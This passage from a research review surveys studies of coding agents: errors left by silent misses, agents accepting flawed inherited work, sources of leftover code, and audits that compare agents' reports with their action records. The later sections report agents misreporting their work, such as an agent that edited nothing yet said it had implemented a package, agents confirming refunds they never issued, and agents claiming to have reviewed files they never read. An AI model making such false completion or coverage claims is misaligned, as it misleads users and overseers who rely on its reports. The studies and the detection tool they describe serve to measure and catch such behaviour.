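Part of that increase is unrelated to the mistake, because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta measured this effect for three models by running the same requests starting from the developers' code.

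| Failure rate on the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After verified work | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The same requests, from the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The last two rows give the fairer comparison. They differ by 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3, although the range for Fable 5 includes zero. All three differences are larger than any authorship gap among the eleven models.

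Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the mistake. The developers' code differs from the agent's in authorship as well as correctness, and a miss may indicate that the code around it is also poor. After a miss, the failure rate was 14 to 26 points higher even when the next request did not touch the missed request's code, though the margins of error were wide. But when agents had repaired the miss after an outside warning, the next request failed about as rarely as after verified work, which suggests that the mistake itself causes most of the additional failures.

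### What the mistakes consist of

Debt can serve as a warning only if these mistakes leave visible traces. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model label the likely cause of each of 4,787 failed requests from the models' first attempts. A request counted as failed if the agent's code failed any of the request's hidden tests or broke a feature that had worked before.

| Cause | First failure in a chain | All failures |
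|---|---|---|
| Broke an existing feature | 44.0% | 27.8% |
| Left part of the request undone | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| Used the wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Left new code unreachable from the tested path | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Other mistake by the agent | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Possible fault in the test or request | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| No label | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The labels are rough, since two models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier sample. Here, a second model re-ran 1,733 doubtful cases and found that a faulty or overly strict test explained 795 of them. It reclassified many of the others as mistakes by the agent, which would bring unfinished requests to about 18% of all failures and unreachable code to about 11%.

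Unreachable code is the closest match to the idea that dead code marks a failure. The agent has written something that may be correct, but the program doesn't use it where the request needed it. Even so, a dead-code tool would find only some of these cases. In this invented example, the request was to accept a new date format in JSON files:

```python
def parse_new_date(text): ...     # correct new code
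def load_csv(path): ...           # calls parse_new_date
def load_json(path): ...          # should call it but doesn't
```

The tool would not flag `parse_new_date` because `load_csv` calls it. Cuadron and Gupta describe similar cases, where the agent connected new code to a neighbour of the function named in the request. They do not report how often the new code had no caller, so 7% to 11% is probably an upper limit on the share of failures that a dead-code tool could catch by flagging uncalled code.

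An unfinished request may leave no trace in the code because the missing part was never written, and a change that breaks an existing feature can still leave the code tidy. In one chain, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers placed above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. GPT-5.6 wrote them correctly, so that two of them could each register a command alone. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three on one function.

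GPT-5.6 had no memory of request 8. It saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and rewrote two of them in a way that stopped them working on their own. The new test passed, as did the 41 application tests that GPT-5.6 could see. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. GPT-5.6 had replaced the working version, so the code contained no second copy to find.

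The agents probably did not know about most of their mistakes. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Having a second agent check the code would have helped little, because none of the ten models could reliably tell wrong implementations from correct ones.

Some agents did have a warning, however. In at least 43 (14%) of 300 silent misses sampled from earlier runs by five models, the agent's test output showed a test still failing the last time it appeared, and the agent later failed that same test in the hidden check. Those agents still submitted the work as complete. The other misses look more like mistakes the agents never noticed, so they would have had no failed attempt to report.

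### Inheriting work that looks finished

In BOBA-Bench, each request is for something new. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice a silent miss if it got the same request again. For SWE-Residual, they ran three models on tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, and Terminal-Bench, where agents work on a whole machine through typed commands. They kept 198 silent misses and gave each one to other agents with the original request, without hinting that the first attempt had failed.

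The DeepSWE results look nearly finished. The median result passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, and just over half fail only one to three. Some of those tests check older features and passed before the work began, so the pass rate can overstate how much of the work is done. Yet all five agents that took over did much worse than when they started the same tasks from scratch.

| Agent, on DeepSWE | Success from scratch | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that end with the same tests failing |
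|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

Success fell by 21 to 54 points on DeepSWE and by 21 to 35 on Terminal-Bench. In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.

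The agents mostly didn't try to repair the code they inherited. If they had failed because the code was too poor to repair, there should be many failed repairs. But in failed runs, 86% to 99% of the lines the first agent had written remained, and no agent discarded the inherited work and started over. The first agent had never edited some of the files that needed changes. The new agents opened these files in 38% to 64% of runs but changed them in only 7% to 15%. When the same agents started from scratch, they changed these files in 41% to 48% of runs.

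Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent judges what is left to do from the existing work without checking that work against the request. GPT-6-Sol was a partial exception. It identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, while three other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30. Poor code may have contributed to those 11 failures.

In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash took over existing work on a requested encryption package. That work failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini passed when it started from scratch. Gemini inspected the changes, confirmed that the visible tests passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. Its final message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Comparing this message with Gemini's empty patch would have shown that the claim was false. A debt metric would have given the same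 score before and after the run because the code hadn't changed.

SWE-Residual shows that an incomplete solution can be a worse starting point than none, even when most of its tests pass. It compares inherited work only with no prior work, so it can't show how the agents would have handled a human's unfinished attempt.

### Why the authorship results differ

CodeThread found drops of up to 13.1 points on agent code, while BOBA-Bench found at most 3.6. One possible reason is that BOBA-Bench used newer models than CodeThread, which used models such as GPT-5 and GLM 4.7. GLM 4.7 did worse on agent code in all four CodeThread benchmarks, whereas the gaps in BOBA-Bench were −2.6 points for GLM-5.2, −0.6 for GLM-5.3 and +0.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash. But the tasks also differed, and newer models don't always produce code that is easier to build on, since Opus 5 had a larger gap than the older Opus 4.8.

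The studies also checked the inherited code differently. CodeThread required an agent's functions to pass the project's existing tests, which may not have covered everything those functions did. BOBA-Bench used tests developers had written for each new feature, and its requests described the behaviour those tests checked. Some of CodeThread's authorship gap may therefore come from mistakes that BOBA-Bench would have caught. In CodeThread, there were about 130 more cases where only the attempt on human code succeeded than cases where only the attempt on agent code did. The 54 failures traced to changed behaviour would account for roughly 40% of that difference if none of the cases where only the attempt on agent code succeeded had a similar cause.

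Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They concluded that these tests relied on details of the developers' solution that were not in the requests. Removing these chains is a reasonable way to make a benchmark fair, but it excludes some cases where agent code did worse. CodeThread may attribute similar failures to agent code.

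Differences between the tasks probably matter too. CodeThread's second step concerns functions the agent has just rewritten, often in large, established projects. In BOBA-Bench, the median project starts with 424 lines of code, and only about 29% of requests use something that the previous request introduced. Agents in BOBA-Bench therefore work less with the code whose quality is in question.

The gaps also look small partly because agents rarely fail in BOBA-Bench when they start from correct code. Who wrote the code still made a noticeable difference for Opus 5, whose success rate fell from 94.8% on human code to 91.2% on its own. Its failure rate therefore rose from 5.2% to 8.8%, an increase of about two-thirds.

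### Debt as a cause and as a marker

These experiments compared work by different authors, or correct work with faulty work, but none varied debt directly. An agent's verified code may contain plenty of duplication and still be a good base. A direct test would give an agent two correct versions of the same program, one clean and one full of duplicates and dead code. For now, the authorship results suggest that debt in verified code adds at most a few points to the next request's failure rate, at least for recent models on small projects. These results also don't measure effort. An agent might succeed as often on messy code but take longer, which would fit the finding of Orlanski and colleagues that code metrics predicted later cost better than later failure.

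Unnoticed mistakes have a larger effect than poor code, and many of them don't look like debt. An agent can break an existing feature or leave out part of a request without adding duplicate or unused code. A tool could flag new error handling that hides a failure, but someone would still have to compare it with the intended behaviour to know whether it is wrong.

Unreachable code is the best candidate for a marker, but its value depends on how often it also appears in successful work. Cuadron and Gupta labelled only the failures, so their data can't show this.

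## Tracing leftover code to the step that wrote it

The experiments so far show that agents can leave duplicate and unneeded code for reasons other than failure. They don't show how often the leftover code in an ordinary patch comes from a failed attempt. In the most direct test so far, Goel and colleagues investigated this in 7,660 patches, using a method they call Delta Residue Attribution.

### From a patch back to its steps

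The method works on patches that pass the task's hidden tests, and it has four stages.

1. A program replays the agent's file edits on the original code and notes, for every line, which step of the trajectory last wrote it. The researchers kept a run only if the replay ended in exactly the patch the agent had submitted, as it did for 96.7% of the runs on their main benchmark.
2. The program splits the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines that someone could undo separately. A new file is a single unit, however long it is.
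3. The program finds the latest step that wrote or deleted any of the unit's lines, and that step gets a role. Debug steps explore the code, reproduce the problem or probe it, for example with a print statement. Fix steps apply the change that the agent presents as its solution, and refine steps revise that change after feedback. Cleanup steps undo earlier edits. Two fixed rules catch the plainest cases, and a language model labels the others from the agent's actions and comments.
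4. The program undoes one unit, keeps the rest of the patch and reruns the hidden tests. If they now fail, the patch needed the unit.

Two figures then describe the patch:

```text
necessity precision = units whose removal makes the tests fail
                      ÷ all units

debug share         = unneeded units last written at a debug step
                      ÷ all unneeded units
```

The imagined date function from the first section, which raises an error on empty text when it should return `None`, shows the calculation. Four of the agent's changes end up in its patch:

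| Unit | Last written at | Role | Tests with the unit undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Step 3 | Probe | Pass |
| Debugging line | Step 4 | Probe | Pass |
| Returning `None` for empty text | Step 5 | Fix | Fail |
| Renamed variable | Step 6 | Refine | Pass |

Only one of the patch's four units is necessary, so its necessity precision is 0.25. Two of the three unnecessary units come from debug steps, so its debug share is 0.67. If real patches looked like this one, most leftover code would come from the agent's debugging.

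### Where the unneeded code came from

The 7,660 patches came from 18 models, all working in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of the patches, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. The other 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, whose longer tasks also supplied the unfinished work in SWE-Residual.

Patch size alone can overstate how bloated an agent's code is. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 13% to documentation and only 21% to code. Many of the tests were useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code for 271 tasks, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for a new feature, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

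In the average SWE-bench Verified patch, about 11% of the code units were unneeded. Of the units in all patches combined, about 26% were unneeded. The second figure is higher because the unneeded code is concentrated in the larger patches. More than half of the patches change the code in only one place, and that one unit is always needed.

| Role of the step that last wrote the code | Needed units | Unneeded units | Share of the role's code that was unneeded |
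|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 25% |
| Refine | 1,074 | 438 | 29% |
| Probe | 182 | 120 | 40% |
| Reproduce | 76 | 33 | 30% |
| Cleanup | 71 | 79 | 53% |

The table covers all but two of the 3,987 unneeded code units. Fix steps wrote 83% of them. Debug steps wrote 154, or 3.9%, and those came from 55 patches. Code from debug steps was unneeded more often than code from fix steps, but agents left very little of it behind. On DeepSWE, debug steps wrote almost the same share of the unneeded code, 3.7%.

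To find out what each unneeded unit of code did, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that call it. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without that unit, and on the developers' version. They could do this for 3,559 of the units.

| Result | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Undoing the unit changed nothing that the scripts could detect | 11.5% |
| It changed behaviour, and the developers' version behaved like the full patch | 35.5% |
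| It changed behaviour, and the developers' version behaved like the patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| It changed behaviour, and the comparison with the developers' version was mixed or matched neither | 8.5% |

89% of the unneeded units changed what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs similar to those in the issue. The units in the second row are not really leftovers, since they do something the developers also wanted but the hidden tests don't check. The largest group is behaviour nobody asked for, which fits the bias towards action that Gloaguen and colleagues found in agents that edited working code. Only 11.5% of the units had no detectable effect, so they are the closest thing here to dead code.

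### A result that depends on what counts

Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered their hypotheses and the results that would count for or against each one. They expected much of the unneeded code to be left over from debugging. A debug share of 0.40 or more would support this. If the share was below 0.15, they would conclude that the unneeded code was part of the fix itself and look for causes in how models are trained.

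Debug steps produced a 0.257 share of all unneeded units, including tests and documentation, which met neither condition. But 4,676 of the 4,898 units from debug steps were in test files, and the agents had written them before the fix as regression tests. When only code is counted, the share is 0.039. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on counting only code, a choice they made after a pilot with two models showed that most extra edits were tests.

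The switch makes sense if the question is whether leftovers come from failed attempts, because a regression test written before the fix is not a failed attempt. The method also can't grade tests properly, because SWE-bench resets the test files before running its own. Undoing an agent's test therefore almost never affects the result, and the method counts the test as unneeded by default.

The result also depends on how the roles are grouped. A refine step may be a response to a failed first attempt. If refine steps counted as debugging, the share for code would be 0.148, just under the registered limit. Adding cleanup steps, where the agent undid earlier edits without fully restoring the original, would raise it to about 0.17. That share would no longer refute the hypothesis, but it would still be far from supporting it.

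The role labels are approximate, and nobody has checked them by hand. A second language model checked 10,000 steps and agreed with 84% of the labels. It agreed on whether a step was debugging at all in 89% of cases. The two models disagreed most often on steps that the first labelled as reproducing the problem and the second labelled as fixing it, so the second model's labels would make the debug share even smaller.

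### Developers and other models as a baseline

Developers also write code that the hidden tests don't require. Goel and colleagues therefore graded the developers' patches for the same tasks, and the result depends on the standard they used:

| A unit counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the hidden tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| the tests fail, or the developers' version shares its behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
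| the tests fail, or removing it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

By the hidden tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left more. By the second standard, 12 models left more than the developers and none left less.

The second standard makes up for gaps in the hidden tests, but it also favours the developers, because it compares their code with itself. Every developer unit that affected behaviour passed, including 84% of the units that the hidden tests had marked as unneeded, compared with 35% for agents. The third standard removes this advantage by accepting any change in behaviour, including changes nobody wanted. Whether agents leave more than developers therefore depends on whether unrequested behaviour counts as leftover code. If it does, they probably leave somewhat more. On DeepSWE, where the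 researchers used only the hidden tests, agents and developers were about equal, at 0.797 and 0.785.

The models that solved fewer tasks did not leave more unneeded code either. On SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation between the share of tasks a model solved and its necessity precision for code was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Adjusting for the tasks each model solved weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.52.

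### Attempts to remove the unneeded code

An overseer doesn't have the hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues also tried ways of finding unneeded code without them. They scored the results by the second of the three standards above.

| Method | Patches | Unneeded code found | Removals that were right | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model audits its own patch | 6,345 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
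| Undo a unit if the agent's own tests still pass | 2,495 | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| The same, but the project's existing tests must pass too | 2,495 | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

In the audit, the model was given the issue and the patch, and had to justify each change or drop it. Its choices were better than chance. Among units that the hidden tests didn't require, it dropped 40.5% of those that added unrequested behaviour, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developers' fix. It still kept about two-thirds of the unneeded code. For three of the 17 models in this trial, a closely related model did the audit because the original was unavailable.

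Pruning with tests found about twice as much, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. Most of the wrongly removed code did something that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests checked. Pruning also requires a test command that someone can rerun, so it covers only 2,495 patches.

In 3,031 of the study's runs, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Stopping at that point would have raised necessity precision for code only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.710, so most of the unneeded code was already in place by then.

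### Solutions the agent gave up

These results count strongly against forgotten debugging as a source of leftover code. They say much less about abandoned implementations.

Suppose the agent in the parser example had given up on `parser_v2.py` and then extended the old parser until it passed the hidden tests. The patch would qualify for the study, and the method would correctly mark the new file as unneeded because the tests would still pass without it. But the agent wrote that file as its solution and revised it when tests failed, so the labelling model would probably label the last step that touched it as fix or refine. The abandoned parser would then be counted in the 94% of unneeded code that comes from those two roles, along with needless checks in fixes that worked the first time.

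Code that an agent last wrote while revising a fix was unneeded 29% of the time, compared with 25% for code from first fixes. The gap was small for every family of models, and widest for Gemini Flash, at 50% and 41%. These figures only partly test whether revising a fix usually leaves a rejected version behind. The small gap might suggest that it doesn't, but a rejected version that the agent never touched again keeps the label of the step that first wrote it, so it would raise the figure for first fixes instead of the figure for revisions. A better test would compare first-fix code in runs with and without a later revision, which the paper does not do.

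Undoing one unit at a time can also hide an abandoned implementation. Suppose another file still contains this line:

```python
from parser_v2 import NewParser    # nothing uses NewParser any more
```

Undoing the new file alone would make the import fail and crash the program, so the method would count the file as needed. Only undoing the file and the import together would show that the program needs neither.

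Task length matters too, because an agent that solves a task on its first attempt has nothing to abandon. Refine steps wrote about 10% of the code units on SWE-bench Verified and about 20% on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks. They also wrote 22% of DeepSWE's unneeded code. Abandoned versions may therefore be more common in longer work, but the evidence from DeepSWE is weaker because the replay couldn't identify the step that wrote 12.7% of its code units.

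### Runs that failed

Goel and colleagues studied only patches that passed the hidden tests, but an overseer is most concerned about patches that fail them. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had reached and edited the right functions. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and several Qwen3 models, working in the open-source software SWE-Agent.

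In 266 of these runs (29.1%), the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch. This figure is rough because the researchers sorted the runs using thresholds, and it is hard to see how a patch could change the right functions if no edit to the file survived. In another 97 runs (10.6%), the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its content with the developers' fix, then later overwrote or damaged that edit.

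Five of the 97 agents had at one point written exactly the developers' fix. When Kim and colleagues recovered those versions and ran the hidden tests on them, all five passed. Each agent had later replaced its correct version and submitted one that failed, so a search of the final code for abandoned work would not have found the fix.

Agents discarded every edit to the right file more often in longer runs, but they damaged nearly correct fixes about equally often at any run length. If the first pattern holds for newer models, the most failed work disappears in the runs that are hardest to supervise.

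### Attempts with no trace in the patch

Agents do much of their trial and error outside the project's files. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 1,200 runs by Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler agent that works through typed commands, for scripts that an agent wrote again with only minor changes. Many were inline scripts, which the agent types directly into a command and never saves to a file. Between 81% and 93% of the repeated inline scripts only inspected something, such as the value of a variable.

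In one Django task, Claude Code wrote four such scripts of 23 to 29 lines to reproduce a bug. Early versions failed because a database table was missing, and later ones hit other setup errors. Each script repeated most of the one before it. The agent solved the task, and the patch contained no sign of the failed scripts.

How many files an agent leaves on disk depends partly on its instructions. Claude Code's built-in prompt includes an instruction never to create files unless they are absolutely necessary, and it created 0.21 draft files per task. Mini-SWE-Agent has no such instruction and created between 2.72 and 7.07 per task, depending on the model. Much of this difference may come from that one instruction, but an overseer who counted stray files would conclude that Mini-SWE-Agent had far more failed attempts.

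Even saved drafts can end up outside the patch. While working on the plotting library Matplotlib, the model MiniMax-M3 wrote `patch.py` at step 55 to change one of the library's files, then `patch2.py` at step 93 and `patch3.py` at step 113 as its fix evolved. The names alone suggest a series of revised attempts, but the patch doesn't include these files because all three were in the computer's temporary folder, outside the project.

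Agents also undo edits to the project itself. Goel and colleagues found 1,259 runs in which the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed, but the later edits left no net change. Some of these edits may have been temporary checks and others failed improvements, but the final patch is the same either way.

Sometimes there is no earlier attempt to find. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs at Amazon Web Services. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 wrote its patch in a single edit in 70% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. The researchers also reconstructed the code after each edit, across all runs, and measured how much ground the agents had lost:

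```text
distance     = share of a known correct patch still missing from the code
backtracking = current distance − smallest distance so far
```

If an agent has written 60% of a correct patch and then overwrites half of that, its distance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and its backtracking is 0.3. Gemini and Opus solved the same share of tasks, but average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Opus. On DeepSWE it was close to zero for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7.

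Low backtracking means that these models rarely destroyed correct code, but they could still have failed often. An agent could write 300 lines that share nothing with the correct patch, delete them all and start again, and its distance would stay at 1 throughout.

### What a trajectory shows that a patch does not

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, built a tool that labels each action in a trajectory by its outcome, such as whether an edit survived to the end or was overwritten by a later edit to the same file, or whether a command failed. In one task, Claude Code reached a fix in 10 steps without a failed action, while OpenCode with the model GLM-5 took 49 steps and failed repeatedly. Both patches passed the hidden tests.

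The tool's results for 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified show how much wasted work can lie behind similar success rates:

| Software and model | Tasks solved | Actions that failed (median) | Actions that failed or were later overwritten (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 8.0% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 3.3% | 7% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 71.6% | 8.3% | 12% |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 4.4% | 8% |
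| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 17.6% | 20% |

In OpenCode, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 solved almost the same share of tasks, but GLM-5's share of failed actions was nearly twice as high. GPT-5.4's share of failed actions was more than twice as high in OpenCode as in Codex, so the failure rate depends on the software as well as the model.

A trajectory can also show that an agent was stuck. In a Django task from the study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit at step 66 that left one test failing. The test checked old behaviour that the task was meant to remove. The agent recognised this but could not decide whether it was allowed to change the test. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without editing the code again, until it ran out of steps.

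But signs of trouble in a trajectory are also weak evidence of failure in any one run. Shu and colleagues defined a search loop as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. This was their most reliable sign, and it appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. Overall, 27% of runs failed, and the reported figures imply that about 34% of runs with a search loop failed. Some of that difference reflects task difficulty, since search loops were twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest.

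The sign that most resembles an abandoned attempt is a repeated cycle in which the agent reads a file, makes an edit that fails or that it later overwrites, and reads the file again. This cycle appeared in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of successful ones, but on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, it was more common in successful runs. An agent that discards a bad edit may be recovering from a mistake, which may be part of succeeding on harder tasks.

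Shu and colleagues also searched for final messages with words such as "fixed" or "done" in runs where no check had succeeded since the last edit to the source code. They found such messages in 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of successful ones. This rule tests only whether the agent had evidence for its claim, and about two-thirds of the runs it flagged had solved the task.

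## Audits of agents' reports against their records

A trajectory can show that an attempt failed, but the failure is unreported only if the agent's account omits or denies it. Checking this requires comparing the report with the record. In 2026, researchers did this for conversations with real developers, file reviews, and projects in which agents built other agents. They found many false claims, but a large share concerned things that can't be seen in code.

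### What agents get wrong about their work

Yang and colleagues searched SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, for cases where a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then conceded or corrected it. They established what was wrong with 339 of these claims by checking the agents' records.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
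| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although two of the page's input fields were unchanged |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for silence without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Calling a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

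In 110 of the overstatements, the agent said the work was complete although a required part was missing or wrong. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver under some condition the promise covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. A few claims count in more than one of these groups.

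An agent can make real edits and pass tests but still falsely report that a task is done. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's fork, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to the wrong repository again before it found the fork and pushed the merge there. The tests were genuine and the code may have been fine, so neither more tests nor a search for dead code would have exposed the problem.

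Yang and colleagues also found that dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent activity, but one case in ten took more than half an hour.

The collection overrepresents false claims that users noticed and agents conceded. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up less than 69% of all false claims.

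### How often reports contain false claims

To get an estimate that didn't depend on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each. The 37% figure comes from this sample, in which 162 of 435 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim and 100 contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because the records were too incomplete to settle some claims. But even a miscounted to-do list is enough to make a report unfaithful, so the share of reports that hid a failed attempt may be far below 37%.

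Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. The study does not cover false claims that nobody challenged. The 339 claims above are not fully independent of this study, because Yang and colleagues found them by searching its cases of misreporting.

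Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of such episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved misreporting rose. False reports may still have become rarer per message, since their share would also rise if other problems declined faster.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked only at failed tasks. On tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, 36% of 1,730 failures ended with the agent claiming success, for instance by confirming a refund it had never issued. In 44%, the agent admitted it could not finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only setting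 that allowed them and may differ in other ways.

Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, where agents use code to operate personal apps such as email and payments. Agents recorded success in 76% of the failures where they recorded an outcome. The runs used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger jobs of creating, extending or improving other agents. They audited 61 final reports from the creation and improvement tasks against each agent's trajectory, files and test feedback. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the agent claimed to have finished, and none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure.

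The audit's count of nine of 40 is low given how bad the results were. In the creation tasks, 23 reports claimed completion, but only three of all 50 runs scored above 50 out of 100 on hidden cases, so at least 20 of the 23 reports described a program that scored 50 or less. The audit found only six of the 23 false because it did not count failure on hidden cases as a contradiction. Most of these agents claimed to have completed a program that scored poorly, without contradicting their own records.

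### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a claim that is easier to check, an agent's account of how it reviewed a set of files. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks agents for both the review and the account in five scenarios: a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs, a billing service, a configuration for cloud infrastructure, and a payments service awaiting release. All the files fit within each model's context limit, so a lack of space could not explain why an agent skipped some.

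The researchers measured coverage from the results of the agent's tool calls. A file counts as touched if at least one line that appears in no other file reached the agent:

```text
agent lists the folder and sees "billing.py"         -> not touched
agent searches for "refund" and gets one line
    that exists only in billing.py                   -> touched
agent opens all of billing.py                        -> touched
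```

This rule is generous, since one line out of a thousand is enough to count a file as touched. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs by twelve models. A language model then compared the agent's final response and any saved report with the list of touched files. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

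Smyth and colleagues had also made sure that every scenario contained one to four planted defects, and they checked which ones each agent reported.

| Outcome of the review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left a gap and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |

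Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The figures combine all the scenarios, so some of the difference could come from scenarios where both false claims and hard-to-find defects were more common. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed the most defects, but they had warned their users.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a separate trial with six models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents working under them. The agents then covered more files, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models.

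OverclaimBench's rates depend on its scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The benchmark tests agents on reviewing code rather than writing it. An agent that skips a file during a review and falsely claims to have read it changes nothing in the repository, so the failure cannot leave duplicates or dead code.

### Checking claims automatically

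Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector that does the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the part of the trajectory that came before it, but not the user's later complaints. The model picks out the checkable claims and looks for the matching evidence. Following the four groups in the taxonomy, it checks:

- whether the agent observed what it reported;
- whether the evidence belongs to the right file or version;
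- whether a claim of completion goes beyond what the agent checked;
- whether anything supports a technical explanation.

It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with a quotation from the report, the evidence and a reason.

In the invented parser example, a checker of this kind should accept the claim that all tests passed, because the last test run supports it. It should reject the claim that the agent replaced the parser, because the trajectory shows the switch back to the old one, and it could do so without finding `parser_v2.py` in the final code.

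The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports in their random sample. The baseline was the same model with the same material, but with only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
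| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error and gives the two classes of claim equal weight:

```text
precision = correct flags ÷ all flags       = 421 ÷ 463 = 90.9%
recall    = correct flags ÷ all unfaithful  = 421 ÷ 484 = 87.0%
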